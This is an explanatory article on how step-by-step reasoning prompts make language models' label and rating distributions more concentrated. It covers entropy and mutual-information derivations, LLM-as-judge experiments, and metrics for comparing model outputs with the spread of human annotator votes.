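# How step-by-step reasoning prompts push language models toward extreme labels in classification and rating tasks

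## Categorical judgements, labels and reasoning prompts

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now do a good deal of the sorting and rating that people used to do by hand. Social scientists use them to code news sentences as fact or opinion, companies use them to flag phishing messages, and developers use one model to grade another's answers. Each of these tasks requires a categorical judgement, in which the model picks one label from a fixed list. The list may be unordered (fact, opinion) or ordered (a rating from 1 to 9). Users often tell the model to write out its reasoning first, which can help it find the right label but can also make its judgement more extreme. The model may put nearly all its probability on one label, or use the ends of a scale more often than people do.

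Take a comment under a news story about a town council: "People like him have no business at public meetings." A moderation guideline offers three labels, "not harmful", "borderline" and "harmful". Suppose 100 people label the comment, and 35 choose "not harmful", 45 "borderline" and 20 "harmful". (These counts are illustrative, as are all later figures for this comment.)

### From scores to probabilities

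A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) sets this out formally. In a labelling task only a few tokens matter, so researchers often give each label a short code such as A, B or C and apply softmax to the codes alone. With a logit $z_i$ for each label and a temperature $T$, the probability of label $i$ is

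$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the labels on the list. At $T = 1$ this is the formula that Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, use to get decisions out of open-weight models.

Suppose the model's scores for the comment are 1.2 for "not harmful", 1.5 for "borderline" and 0.6 for "harmful". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.34, 0.47 and 0.19, close to the human split. They depend only on the gaps between scores. "Borderline" scores 0.3 higher than "not harmful", which makes it 1.35 times as likely. A gap of 4 would make it about 55 times as likely.

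Temperature widens or narrows those gaps. At $T = 0.5$ the comment gets 0.32, 0.58 and 0.10; at $T = 2$ it gets 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) describes temperature as a randomisation parameter, with high values pushing the model towards choosing evenly and a value of zero making it always take the most likely token. Temperature never changes which label is most likely, but text before the answer can, because the model computes the scores from everything that precedes them. This is how written reasoning affects the label.

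Softmax guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1, but *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) points out that it does not guarantee calibration. In a calibrated model, answers with a probability of 0.75 are right about 75% of the time.

### Direct prompts, chain-of-thought prompts and reasoning-trained models

A direct prompt tells the model to give only the label. A chain-of-thought prompt tells it to write out its reasoning before giving the label, a technique that Burnham credits to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. The reasoning text that a model writes for one item is called a trace. For the council comment, the model might write in one trace that the commenter wants to shut a person out of civic life, and label the comment "harmful". In another, it might treat the remark as a complaint about one man's conduct, and label it "not harmful". The same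 model can produce both traces because it normally samples each one token by token.

Reasoning-trained models need no such instruction. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, to write long reasoning before every answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares them with ordinary chat models. To keep the comparison fair, it uses pairs built on the same base model, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Even so, switching to a reasoning-trained model changes the model as well as the text before the answer, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt changes only the text. An effect found with one method therefore need not appear with the other.

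A true direct prompt is also not always available. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on about 92,000 decision questions, with reasoning turned off wherever possible. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, do not allow this, so the study ran them at the lowest reasoning effort. Asking such a model for "the label only" shortens the visible answer, but the model still reasons first.

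### Hard labels, soft labels and why people disagree

By majority vote, the hard label for the council comment is "borderline", although only 45 of the 100 people chose it. The soft label keeps the full split of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Soft labels need several annotators per item, and more annotators make them more precise. ChaosNLI, a widely used dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, has 100 judgements per item. The politeness dataset POPQUORN has fewer than seven on average, so a single vote changes a label's share by about 15 percentage points.

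Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when people legitimately disagree, the soft label is itself the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. If annotators split 60–40 on an item, they would prefer a model that reports 60% to one that reports certainty, even though both models choose the majority label.

Model output can also be reduced to a single label. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) took category probabilities from three models, with reasoning disabled, and compared them with the top category alone. For a set of news sentences with five human judgements each, they grouped the sentences by a model's top label. Within the "factual" and "writer opinion" groups, the share of people who chose that label generally rose with the model's probability for it. There was no comparable trend for "mixed". The probabilities that a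 hard label discards can therefore carry information about human judgements, at least for some categories.

This matters more because sloppy work causes only some of the disagreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes error, where an annotator did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer, and from subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs. All three could produce disagreement about the council comment. Someone may have clicked the wrong button, the guideline may not specify whether calling for a person's exclusion counts as harm, and two careful people with the same guideline may differ on how much rudeness public life should tolerate.

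Missing context is another cause. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which an annotator cannot judge without knowing who wrote it. The meaning of "people like him" similarly depends on whether "him" refers to someone who threw a chair at the last meeting or to a member of a religious minority. Annotators' backgrounds also shift labels in consistent directions. *NUTMEG* (2025) cites a finding that conservative annotators are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

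*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an estimate of how much disagreement is plain error in two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. The estimate covers only two datasets, but it agrees with Ni and colleagues' summary of the earlier literature, which attributes most disagreement to systematic causes and a smaller part to carelessness.

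### Three read-outs

To compare a model with a soft label, a researcher needs a distribution from the model. The three usual ways to get one measure different things.

Token probabilities are the softmax values of the label tokens at the point where the answer is due. Under a direct prompt there is one such distribution per item. After reasoning there is one per trace. Write $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for a trace and $y$ for a label:

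$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Reading the label tokens' probabilities after a single trace gives $p(y \mid x, r)$, the model's judgement given that trace. If the trace ends "so the comment is harmful", that label may get 0.98, even though another run would have argued the opposite. In contrast, $p(y \mid x)$ averages over every trace the model might have written. Duan and colleagues roughly approximate this average by generating two traces per question and averaging the two distributions. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities to compare the same model before and after its reasoning.

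Measuring the probability a model assigns to a label can be difficult in practice. A label written as a word may span several tokens. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the label SUPPORTS splits into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and its score is the sum of their log-probabilities. One word can also have several spellings, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of "red", "Red" and both versions with a leading space. A more serious problem is that a model may open with "I would answer", in which case the first token is not the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported that first-token probabilities in instruction-tuned models do not match the answers those models write. The problem may be smaller at the end of a reasoning trace. For one model, Qwen3.8-27B, Duan and colleagues found that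 the top label token agreed with the written answer in every trace they checked.

Repeated sampling needs no access to token probabilities. The researcher runs the same prompt many times and counts the labels. Each run writes a fresh trace, so the counts estimate the average over traces, which is the left-hand side of the formula. Ni and colleagues drew ten answers per item, and *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used five. Samples this small give coarse estimates, and a label with a true probability of 0.05 will fail to appear in ten runs about 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also sharpens the distribution, even for direct answers. At 0.7, a common setting, direct answers on the council comment would settle at 0.34, 0.52 and 0.14.

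For a stated distribution, the model writes the numbers out as text. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a prompt that tells a model to guess how annotators rated a reply for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. The answer to such a prompt is a forecast about other people, whereas label tokens and repeated answers show how the model itself would label the comment. A model that answers "borderline" on every run can still write that 35% of people would say "not harmful". The term "stated distribution" also covers answers to prompts that ask for the model's own probability for each option, as Chen, Liu and colleagues do with closed models.

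When a model states a probability distribution, the distribution is generated text and varies between runs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.3-70B assigned probabilities to a traveller's choice among 300 airports. For departures from one airport, a single response gave some probability to 19 destinations, while 20 responses together gave some probability to 32.

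Different ways of measuring a model's answer distribution can disagree even when the right answer is in the prompt. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how a coin was biased and had them simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the bias. The models came much closer when they wrote out the distribution or a string of 30 flips in a single output. The string differs from repeated sampling because the model can see its earlier flips while writing the next. With newer models and human data, *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe a population's answers more accurately than they reproduce them when sampled. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do the reverse. Token probabilities concentrated on a few answers therefore do not prove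 that the model lacks information about the spread of human opinion.

### Three meanings of "more extreme"

With the direct prompt, the three labels for the council comment have probabilities of 0.34, 0.47 and 0.19. The middle label is the most likely, the two end labels together have a probability of 0.53, and two runs at temperature 1 would give the same label 37% of the time. Reasoning could make this judgement "more extreme" in any of three senses.

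Concentration means that most of the probability falls on one label, which can be any label on the scale. Suppose the model puts 0.97 probability on a single label after every trace, and that label is "not harmful" in 34 traces out of 100, "borderline" in 47 and "harmful" in 19. The two end labels together still get about 0.54 of the probability on average, and two runs still agree 37% of the time. Reasoning would therefore greatly change the token probabilities measured after a single trace, but barely change the label counts over many runs.

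End-category use is how often the model picks the lowest or highest category. If we swap two of the original probabilities, so that "not harmful" has 0.47 and "borderline" has 0.34, the total for the end categories rises from 0.53 to 0.66, but the top probability and the chance that two runs agree stay the same. A model can also be highly concentrated and rarely use the ends, for example if it puts 0.97 on "borderline" in every run. End-category use should be compared with a human rate, particularly on short scales. With three labels, random picks land on an end two times in three, and the people in this example picked an end 55% of the time.

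Less variation between runs is easiest to isolate when the model states a distribution over the labels. For example, the stated share for "borderline" might range from 0.30 to 0.64 under one prompt and from 0.45 to 0.49 under another, with an average of 0.47 under both and no change in the averages for the other two labels. The runs are more alike under the second prompt, but the typical distribution is no narrower and no closer to the extreme labels. When the model gives only a single label, temperature zero can create a similar illusion, because the model writes "borderline" every time even though that label's probability is still only 0.47.

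Published studies usually measure only one of three effects, which are concentration on fewer options, movement toward the ends of the scale, and variation between runs. Chen, Liu and colleagues found concentration when up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's average probability for its chosen option from 81.4% to 97.4%. Their figure pools questions with and without an ordered scale, so it cannot show movement toward the ends, and they drew only one response per request, so they did not measure variation between runs. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rate chatbot answers from 1 to 9. On a scale rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of the rating distribution on one benchmark was 0.103 without a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.039 with one. This also shows concentration but not movement toward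 the ends, because a distribution packed tightly around 5 has the same small standard deviation as one packed just as tightly around 8.

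## How a chain of reasoning concentrates probability on one answer

In both those studies, the researchers read the label probabilities after a single reasoning trace per item. Another trace might have supported a different label, so using only one could by itself explain much of the narrowing they found.

### One trace against the average of many

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For labels with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

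$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. With three labels, it peaks at 1.58 bits, when each label has a third. The direct answer to the council comment gives the labels probabilities of 0.34, 0.47 and 0.19. Its entropy is 1.50 bits, close to that of an even split.

When the model reasons first, its overall label distribution $p(y \mid x)$ is, as before, the average of $p(y \mid x, r)$ over the traces $r$ that it might write, weighted by their probabilities $p(r \mid x)$. Let $H(Y \mid x)$ be the entropy of this average. Let $H(Y \mid x, R)$ be the entropy that remains once a trace is on the page, averaged over all the traces the model might write. Putting the sum over traces into the entropy formula gives

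$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_r p(r \mid x) \sum_y p(y \mid x, r) \log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

The formula for $H(Y \mid x, R)$ is the same except that $p(y \mid x, r)$ stands inside the logarithm. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid x, R) = \sum_r p(r \mid x) \sum_y p(y \mid x, r) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)} = I(Y; R \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between label and trace, which is the average number of bits that a trace reveals about the label. For each trace, the inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The label's entropy after one trace is therefore lower, on average, than the entropy of the label distribution averaged over all traces, unless the trace makes no difference to the label. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez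 and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantities for reasoning models, including for partly written traces.

Suppose that, under a reasoning prompt, 60% of the model's traces on the council comment support "harmful", 30% support "borderline" and 10% support "not harmful". After each trace, the model assigns a probability of 0.96 to the label that trace supports and 0.02 to each of the others.

| | Share of traces | "harmful" | "borderline" | "not harmful" | Entropy (bits) |
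|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace for "harmful" | 60% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Trace for "borderline" | 30% | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Trace for "not harmful" | 10% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Average over all traces | | 0.584 | 0.302 | 0.114 | 1.33 |

The mutual information is 1.33 − 0.28 = 1.05 bits, so about four-fifths of the model's uncertainty is about which trace it will write.

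The inequality holds on average across traces, but an individual trace can violate it. For example, 90% of traces for an easier comment might end with 0.98 on "harmful" and 0.01 on each other label, while the remaining 10% end undecided, with a third on each label. The average distribution then has about 0.50 bits of entropy, while an undecided trace has 1.58 bits.

Studies of rating scales usually report standard deviation instead of entropy. Variance can be split similarly: the variance of the average distribution equals the mean variance within a trace plus the variance of the traces' mean scores. If "not harmful", "borderline" and "harmful" count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the standard deviation in the table is 0.16 for a "harmful" trace, 0.10 for a "borderline" trace, and 0.35 for the average distribution.

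### Why this does not make reasoning sharper than a direct answer

The derivation does not cover the direct prompt, whose distribution need not equal the average over traces. In the running example, the direct answer has 1.50 bits of entropy and the average after reasoning has 1.33, so reasoning sharpens the judgement slightly. Suppose instead that the direct answer to another comment had label probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, or 0.54 bits, and that the traces behaved as in the table. Reasoning would then more than double the entropy of the model's overall judgement, from 0.54 bits to 1.33, but comparing a single trace with the direct answer would still show a drop, from 0.54 bits to 0.28.

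The direct answer and the average over traces coincide in the idealised case of a coherent Bayesian reasoner whose direct answer expresses its starting belief. Such a reasoner cannot predict which way further thought will move its belief, because if it could, it would already have updated. Its expected belief after reasoning therefore equals its belief before, which is called the martingale property. If a model met these conditions, the mutual information computed above would account for all the narrowing in a single trace.

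Language models do not seem to behave this way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate judge model read the text and scored the belief expressed at the start and at the end, from 0 to 1. The researchers then regressed the change in belief on the starting belief:

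$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

Under the martingale property, the slope $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive slope means that high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.1 and no average change at 0.5, a starting belief of 0.8 would rise to 0.83 on average, and one of 0.2 would fall to 0.17. He et al. found that starting beliefs predicted the changes across models, subjects and system prompts, usually in the direction of entrenchment.

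This kind of entrenchment would sharpen the average over traces, in addition to the narrowing within each trace. The evidence is indirect, though, because a judge model inferred the beliefs from prose, and the "before" belief comes from the opening of a longer output, which may differ from the model's answer to a direct prompt. A direct test would compare label probabilities from a direct prompt with those from many traces on the same items.

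### Judges' scores with and without reasoning

The fullest comparison of single reasoning traces with direct answers comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested four models as judges of other models' output: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model specialised in evaluation. Each judge rated one chatbot answer from 1 to 9 (pointwise scoring), rated two answers in the same prompt (pairwise scoring), and named the better of two answers without rating them (pairwise ranking). In both pairwise formats, the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

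Only the chain-of-thought version asked for a short explanation before the verdict. The researchers generated the explanation greedily, taking the most likely token at each step, so every item had one trace. A greedy trace is not a random draw from the traces the model might write, so even the inequality above does not strictly apply to it. They then read the verdict's token probabilities at temperature 1. The table gives the average standard deviation of those probabilities for two of the judges, on scales from 0 to 1. RewardBench and MT-Bench are collections of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer.

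| Judge and format | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pointwise scoring | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise scoring | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
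| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

The spread is smaller after reasoning in all twelve comparisons. In GPT-4o's pointwise scoring of RewardBench on a nine-point scale, the spread is about 0.8 of a point without reasoning and 0.3 with it. In pairwise ranking, GPT-4o put almost all of its probability on one answer after a short explanation.

A near-certain verdict can still depend on the order in which the answers appear. When GPT-4o ranked RewardBench pairs in both orders, its two verdicts differed by an average of 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without. The average squared difference was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. Squaring leaves a difference of 1 unchanged but shrinks a difference of 0.3 to 0.09, so the average difference and the average squared difference can nearly match, as they do with reasoning, only if almost every difference is close to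 0 or 1. With reasoning, then, swapping the answers usually changed almost nothing, but it reversed a near-certain verdict in roughly one pair out of twelve. Without reasoning, the disagreement came largely from partial shifts.

Even without reasoning, the score distributions had nearly a single peak. Wang and colleagues measured how much probability they would have to add to give each distribution exactly one peak. For GPT-4o's scores on MT-Bench, which used a nine-point scale, this was about 1% of the total without reasoning and almost nothing with it. Reasoning therefore mostly narrowed the spread around one peak rather than removing a second one.

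The narrower distributions still carried some information about human disagreement. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human judgements each, the researchers correlated the spread of the human verdicts with the spread implied by the model's scores. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores, the rank correlation was 0.24 without reasoning and 0.21 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.14 to 0.21 with reasoning. These correlations are weak, but GPT-4o's barely changed while the standard deviation fell by nearly two-thirds, so reasoning did little to change which comparisons had more spread.

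### When the lost spread costs accuracy

Whether the narrowing does harm depends partly on how the researcher turns the distribution into a score. Most evaluations keep only the most likely score. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that this gives many different distributions the same score, whereas taking the mean preserves more information about each distribution.

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives a second answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6. If reasoning raises the probability of a 7 to 0.98 for both answers, leaving 0.02 on 8 for the first and 0.02 on 6 for the second, the means become 7.02 and 6.98. The first answer still has the higher mean, but a small error can now outweigh the difference.

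Ties on RewardBench follow this pattern. Reasoning broke some ties but left less information for settling the rest. When the most likely pointwise score was used, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs without reasoning and 13% with it. Comparing the means of the score distributions on the tied pairs gave 72% accuracy without reasoning and 64% with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning reduced ties from 35% to 27% of pairs, and accuracy on the tied pairs fell from 69% to 60%.

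Over all judges and formats, the mean score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Dropping the explanation also helped the mean more, raising its pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the four judges, compared with 1.4 for the most likely score. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% using the mean and from 69.6% to 72.2% using the most likely score.

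With the mean, the direct prompt did better in 30 of the 40 scoring comparisons, which covered four judges, two scoring formats and five sets of test items. For the smaller judges' pointwise scores, Wang and colleagues attribute the result to sharpening, in which the judge commits to one reasoning trace and loses its initial uncertainty.

The advantage of removing reasoning was much less clear for GPT-4o, the strongest judge. Without reasoning, its pointwise accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.0% on RewardBench but fell from 83.6% to 83.2% on MT-Bench. The direct prompt was more accurate on only two of the five sets of items behind those figures. The large gains came from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, whose explanations may also have been worse. The study does not separate the effect of bad reasoning from that of lost spread in the probabilities, although the larger gain for the mean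 is what one would expect from lost spread.

In pairwise ranking, where judges picked the better of two answers without first scoring them, small judges were more accurate with the explanation, the reverse of the scoring result. On MT-Bench, removing it cut the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B from 75.4% to 33.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 80.0% to 76.5% and Mistral-7B from 73.5% to 65.5%. Without the explanation, GPT-4o improved on RewardBench (88.6% to 90.5%) but declined on MT-Bench (87.3% to 85.9%). Llama-3.1-8B's distributions were narrower after reasoning in both tasks, even though its accuracy rose in ranking and fell in scoring. The researchers think that comparing two answers is harder for a judge than scoring them, and that reasoning helps a small model more than the lost information hurts it.

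All these results are limited because the researchers tried only one reasoning prompt per format and did not average over many traces. They compared a single trace with a direct answer, so the results don't show whether reasoning would still have done worse if each judge had written twenty explanations.

Other work suggests that a single run hides some of the spread in a model's ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response at a temperature of 0.7 and found that one rating in five, and often more, differed from the most frequent score. That figure combines variation between reasoning traces with variation in the final choice of number, so it does not show how much of the spread comes from the reasoning.

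The judges date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on current ones. The narrowing has also appeared in newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B, which Chen, Liu and colleagues tested. It is unclear whether, for judges that reason at length by default, the narrowing still reduces accuracy and the mean still recovers more than the most likely score.

In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same narrowing outside grading. They compared prompts containing four worked examples of reasoning with standard prompts on three tasks with fixed answer options: multiple-choice algebra, yes-or-no questions about sport, and tracking whether a coin is still heads up. Token entropy was substantially lower with the reasoning examples. They too used greedy decoding, so they also compared a single reasoning trace with a direct answer. They computed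 entropy over the whole vocabulary at each generated token, so part of the drop may reflect more predictable wording.

### When the narrowing happens within a trace

The averaging argument does not establish whether a model settles on its answer gradually or all at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes how researchers test this by interrupting the model after each step of its reasoning trace. They add the marker that ends its thinking, then the opening words of an answer, which the model completes. Doing this before the first step gives an answer with no reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) applies the same technique to four-option questions.

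Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used it on 100 problems from coding, mathematics, science and logic, with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Entropy stayed high at first, then fell abruptly to a low level. The drop came 30% to 34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, forced answers were right less than 20% of the time before the drop and more than 60% of the time after it. After the correct answer appeared, the models kept writing, often for more than 30% of the trace.

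The published average curve may exaggerate how steep the drop is. Xu and colleagues aligned the traces at their sharpest decline before averaging them, which would produce a visible step even in fairly noisy data. Their plots of individual traces are better evidence, and they also show abrupt drops.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found a similar jump by tracking three models' confidence sentence by sentence on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence then stayed high to the end, even where the model later questioned or rechecked its answer in writing. Depending on the dataset, the jump came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68%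 for gpt-oss-20b.

They also corrupted the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on harder mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. On problems like these, most of the concentration therefore depends on the text up to the jump, and cutting a trace short would restore the spread only if the cut came before the jump.

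These figures describe selected cases. Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that the model could already solve without reasoning, and kept only traces in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. An item on which a model starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.97 would be excluded, and many labelling items probably follow this pattern. gpt-oss-20b also sometimes assigned high probability, 0.69 on average, to an answer that it later abandoned, so high confidence partway through a trace does not guarantee the same label at the end.

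*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a more gradual build-up. The model already gave the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the trials that ended correctly, and its accuracy climbed steadily as it received more of a known-correct chain. Sudden jumps on individual problems could still produce this pattern, because accuracy averaged over many problems rises smoothly if the jumps occur at different points.

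The same work helps explain why the final probabilities are so extreme. Once a chain is complete, a model mostly copies the answer stated in it and does not work through the steps again. For the council comment, the 0.96 after a trace would mostly reflect the trace's closing sentence, and would give little indication of how close the decision was three sentences earlier.

### Low entropy and right answers

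Entropy can fall during reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut reasoning traces at the start and at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, and sampled eight answers at each point. Entropy fell in much the same way across models and levels of difficulty, and it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a step of reasoning can reduce entropy without making the correct answer more likely on average. For example, suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.40 on the correct label and 0.30 on each of two wrong ones. If it ends with 0.96 on one wrong label and 0.02 on each of the other two labels, entropy drops from 1.57 bits to 0.28, while the correct label's probability drops from 0.40 to 0.02.

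Whether a model becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain often depends on its training. Researchers tested sixteen models on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions and harder algebra. For each reasoning trace, they correlated the entropy of the answer with the surprisal of the correct one, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. A positive correlation means that the model became more certain as the correct answer became more probable. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained only to predict text, and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version. Training for reasoning did not guarantee a positive correlation. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on the harder algebra, where the correct answer became less probable as the model became more certain.

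Every question in these benchmarks has a single correct answer, but the council comment does not, so the correlation is undefined for it. Training on problems with checkable answers also gives no obvious reason to expect a drop in entropy to track anything about how people split.

### Cases where reasoning leaves the model less certain

Entropy does not always fall from step to step. *Think or Not?* (2025) tracked entropy in the reasoning-trained model QwQ-32B on several benchmarks. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems with two possible answers, it first rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that the early steps opened up possibilities the model had initially discounted.

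This is consistent with the mutual-information result, which also applies to partial traces but assumes that the model is free to finish its reasoning. Under that assumption, each further step cannot increase the entropy of the eventual answer, on average over the steps the model might write. If the model is instead forced to answer after two steps, its answer distribution need not be narrower than the one it would have given at the outset. The direct answer is the forced answer at step zero, which also explains why the derivation cannot show whether direct answers are more or less spread out than answers reached by reasoning.

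In most of the study's tasks, full reasoning still ended with higher confidence than skipping the thinking. The exception was CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where QwQ-32B ended with higher confidence when it skipped the thinking, and accuracy was almost the same (85.0% without the thinking and 85.3% with it). The researchers skipped the thinking by filling in the model's reasoning block with a sentence saying that it would answer directly. The model still wrote 179 tokens on average, against 606 with full reasoning, so the comparison is between a short explanation and a long one. Of the study's benchmarks, CommonsenseQA is probably the closest to judging a comment at a glance, although each of its questions has one official answer.

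## Scoring against one correct label and against the spread of human labels

A narrow distribution can score better than a broad one against the hard label (the majority vote) but worse against the soft label (the full split of votes).

In the formulas below, $h_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$, $q_k$ is the model's probability for that label, and $m$ is the majority label. Each formula except accuracy and F1 scores a single item, and researchers then average the scores over the test set.

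### Scores that use the hard label

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's top label matches the majority label. For $N$ items,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k q_{ik} = \arg\max_k h_{ik}\right]$$

If 90% of comments are "not harmful", a model that always gives that label is 90% accurate. F1 exposes such a model by scoring each label separately. For label $k$, let $TP_k$ be the number of items that correctly receive the label, $FP_k$ the number that wrongly receive it, and $FN_k$ the number that should have received it but did not. Then

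$$F_1(k) = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores. With three labels, the model that always answers "not harmful" scores 0.95, 0 and 0, so its macro F1 is only 0.32.

Accuracy and F1 cannot detect concentration because they depend only on the top label. Raising that label's probability from 0.50 to 0.96 changes neither score. Singh and colleagues trained some classifiers on majority labels and others on the full split of votes. On two datasets, the two kinds had nearly the same accuracy, but training on the full split brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes. On the politeness dataset POPQUORN, both kinds were 52.0% accurate, but the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the annotators was 0.43 after training on majority labels and 0.36 after training on the full split. On a set of ambiguous images, training on majority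 labels gave 78.5% accuracy and a divergence of 0.60, while training on the full split gave 78.1% and 0.41.

Log loss and the Brier score do use the probabilities:

$$\text{log loss} = -\ln q_m \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \sum_k \left(q_k - \mathbb{1}[k=m]\right)^2$$

With natural logarithms, log loss is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Both scores reach zero only when the model puts all its probability on the majority label. They therefore reward concentrating probability on that label, even if 45% of the annotators chose something else. Expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy over many items, can also miss disagreement among annotators. Ni and colleagues point out that a model that is 100% confident in the majority label on a 60–40 item has no calibration error, even though its prediction reflects none of the disagreement.

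### Scores that use the soft label

Cross-entropy extends log loss to the soft label by weighting each label's term by the share of annotators who chose it. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) sets the hard and soft versions side by side. The soft version is

$$-\sum_k h_k \ln q_k = H(h) + \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,q) = \sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{q_k}$$

The term $H(h)$ is the entropy of the annotators' split, which the model's prediction does not affect. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's distribution equals the annotators', so the best prediction reproduces their split exactly.

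Raw cross-entropy is a poor measure of how well a model did on one item because it includes the entropy term. A perfect prediction for a 55–35–10 split scores 0.93, while a model that gives the right label a probability of only 0.50 on a unanimous item gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.69. Comparing two prompts on the same items avoids this problem because the entropy term is the same for both.

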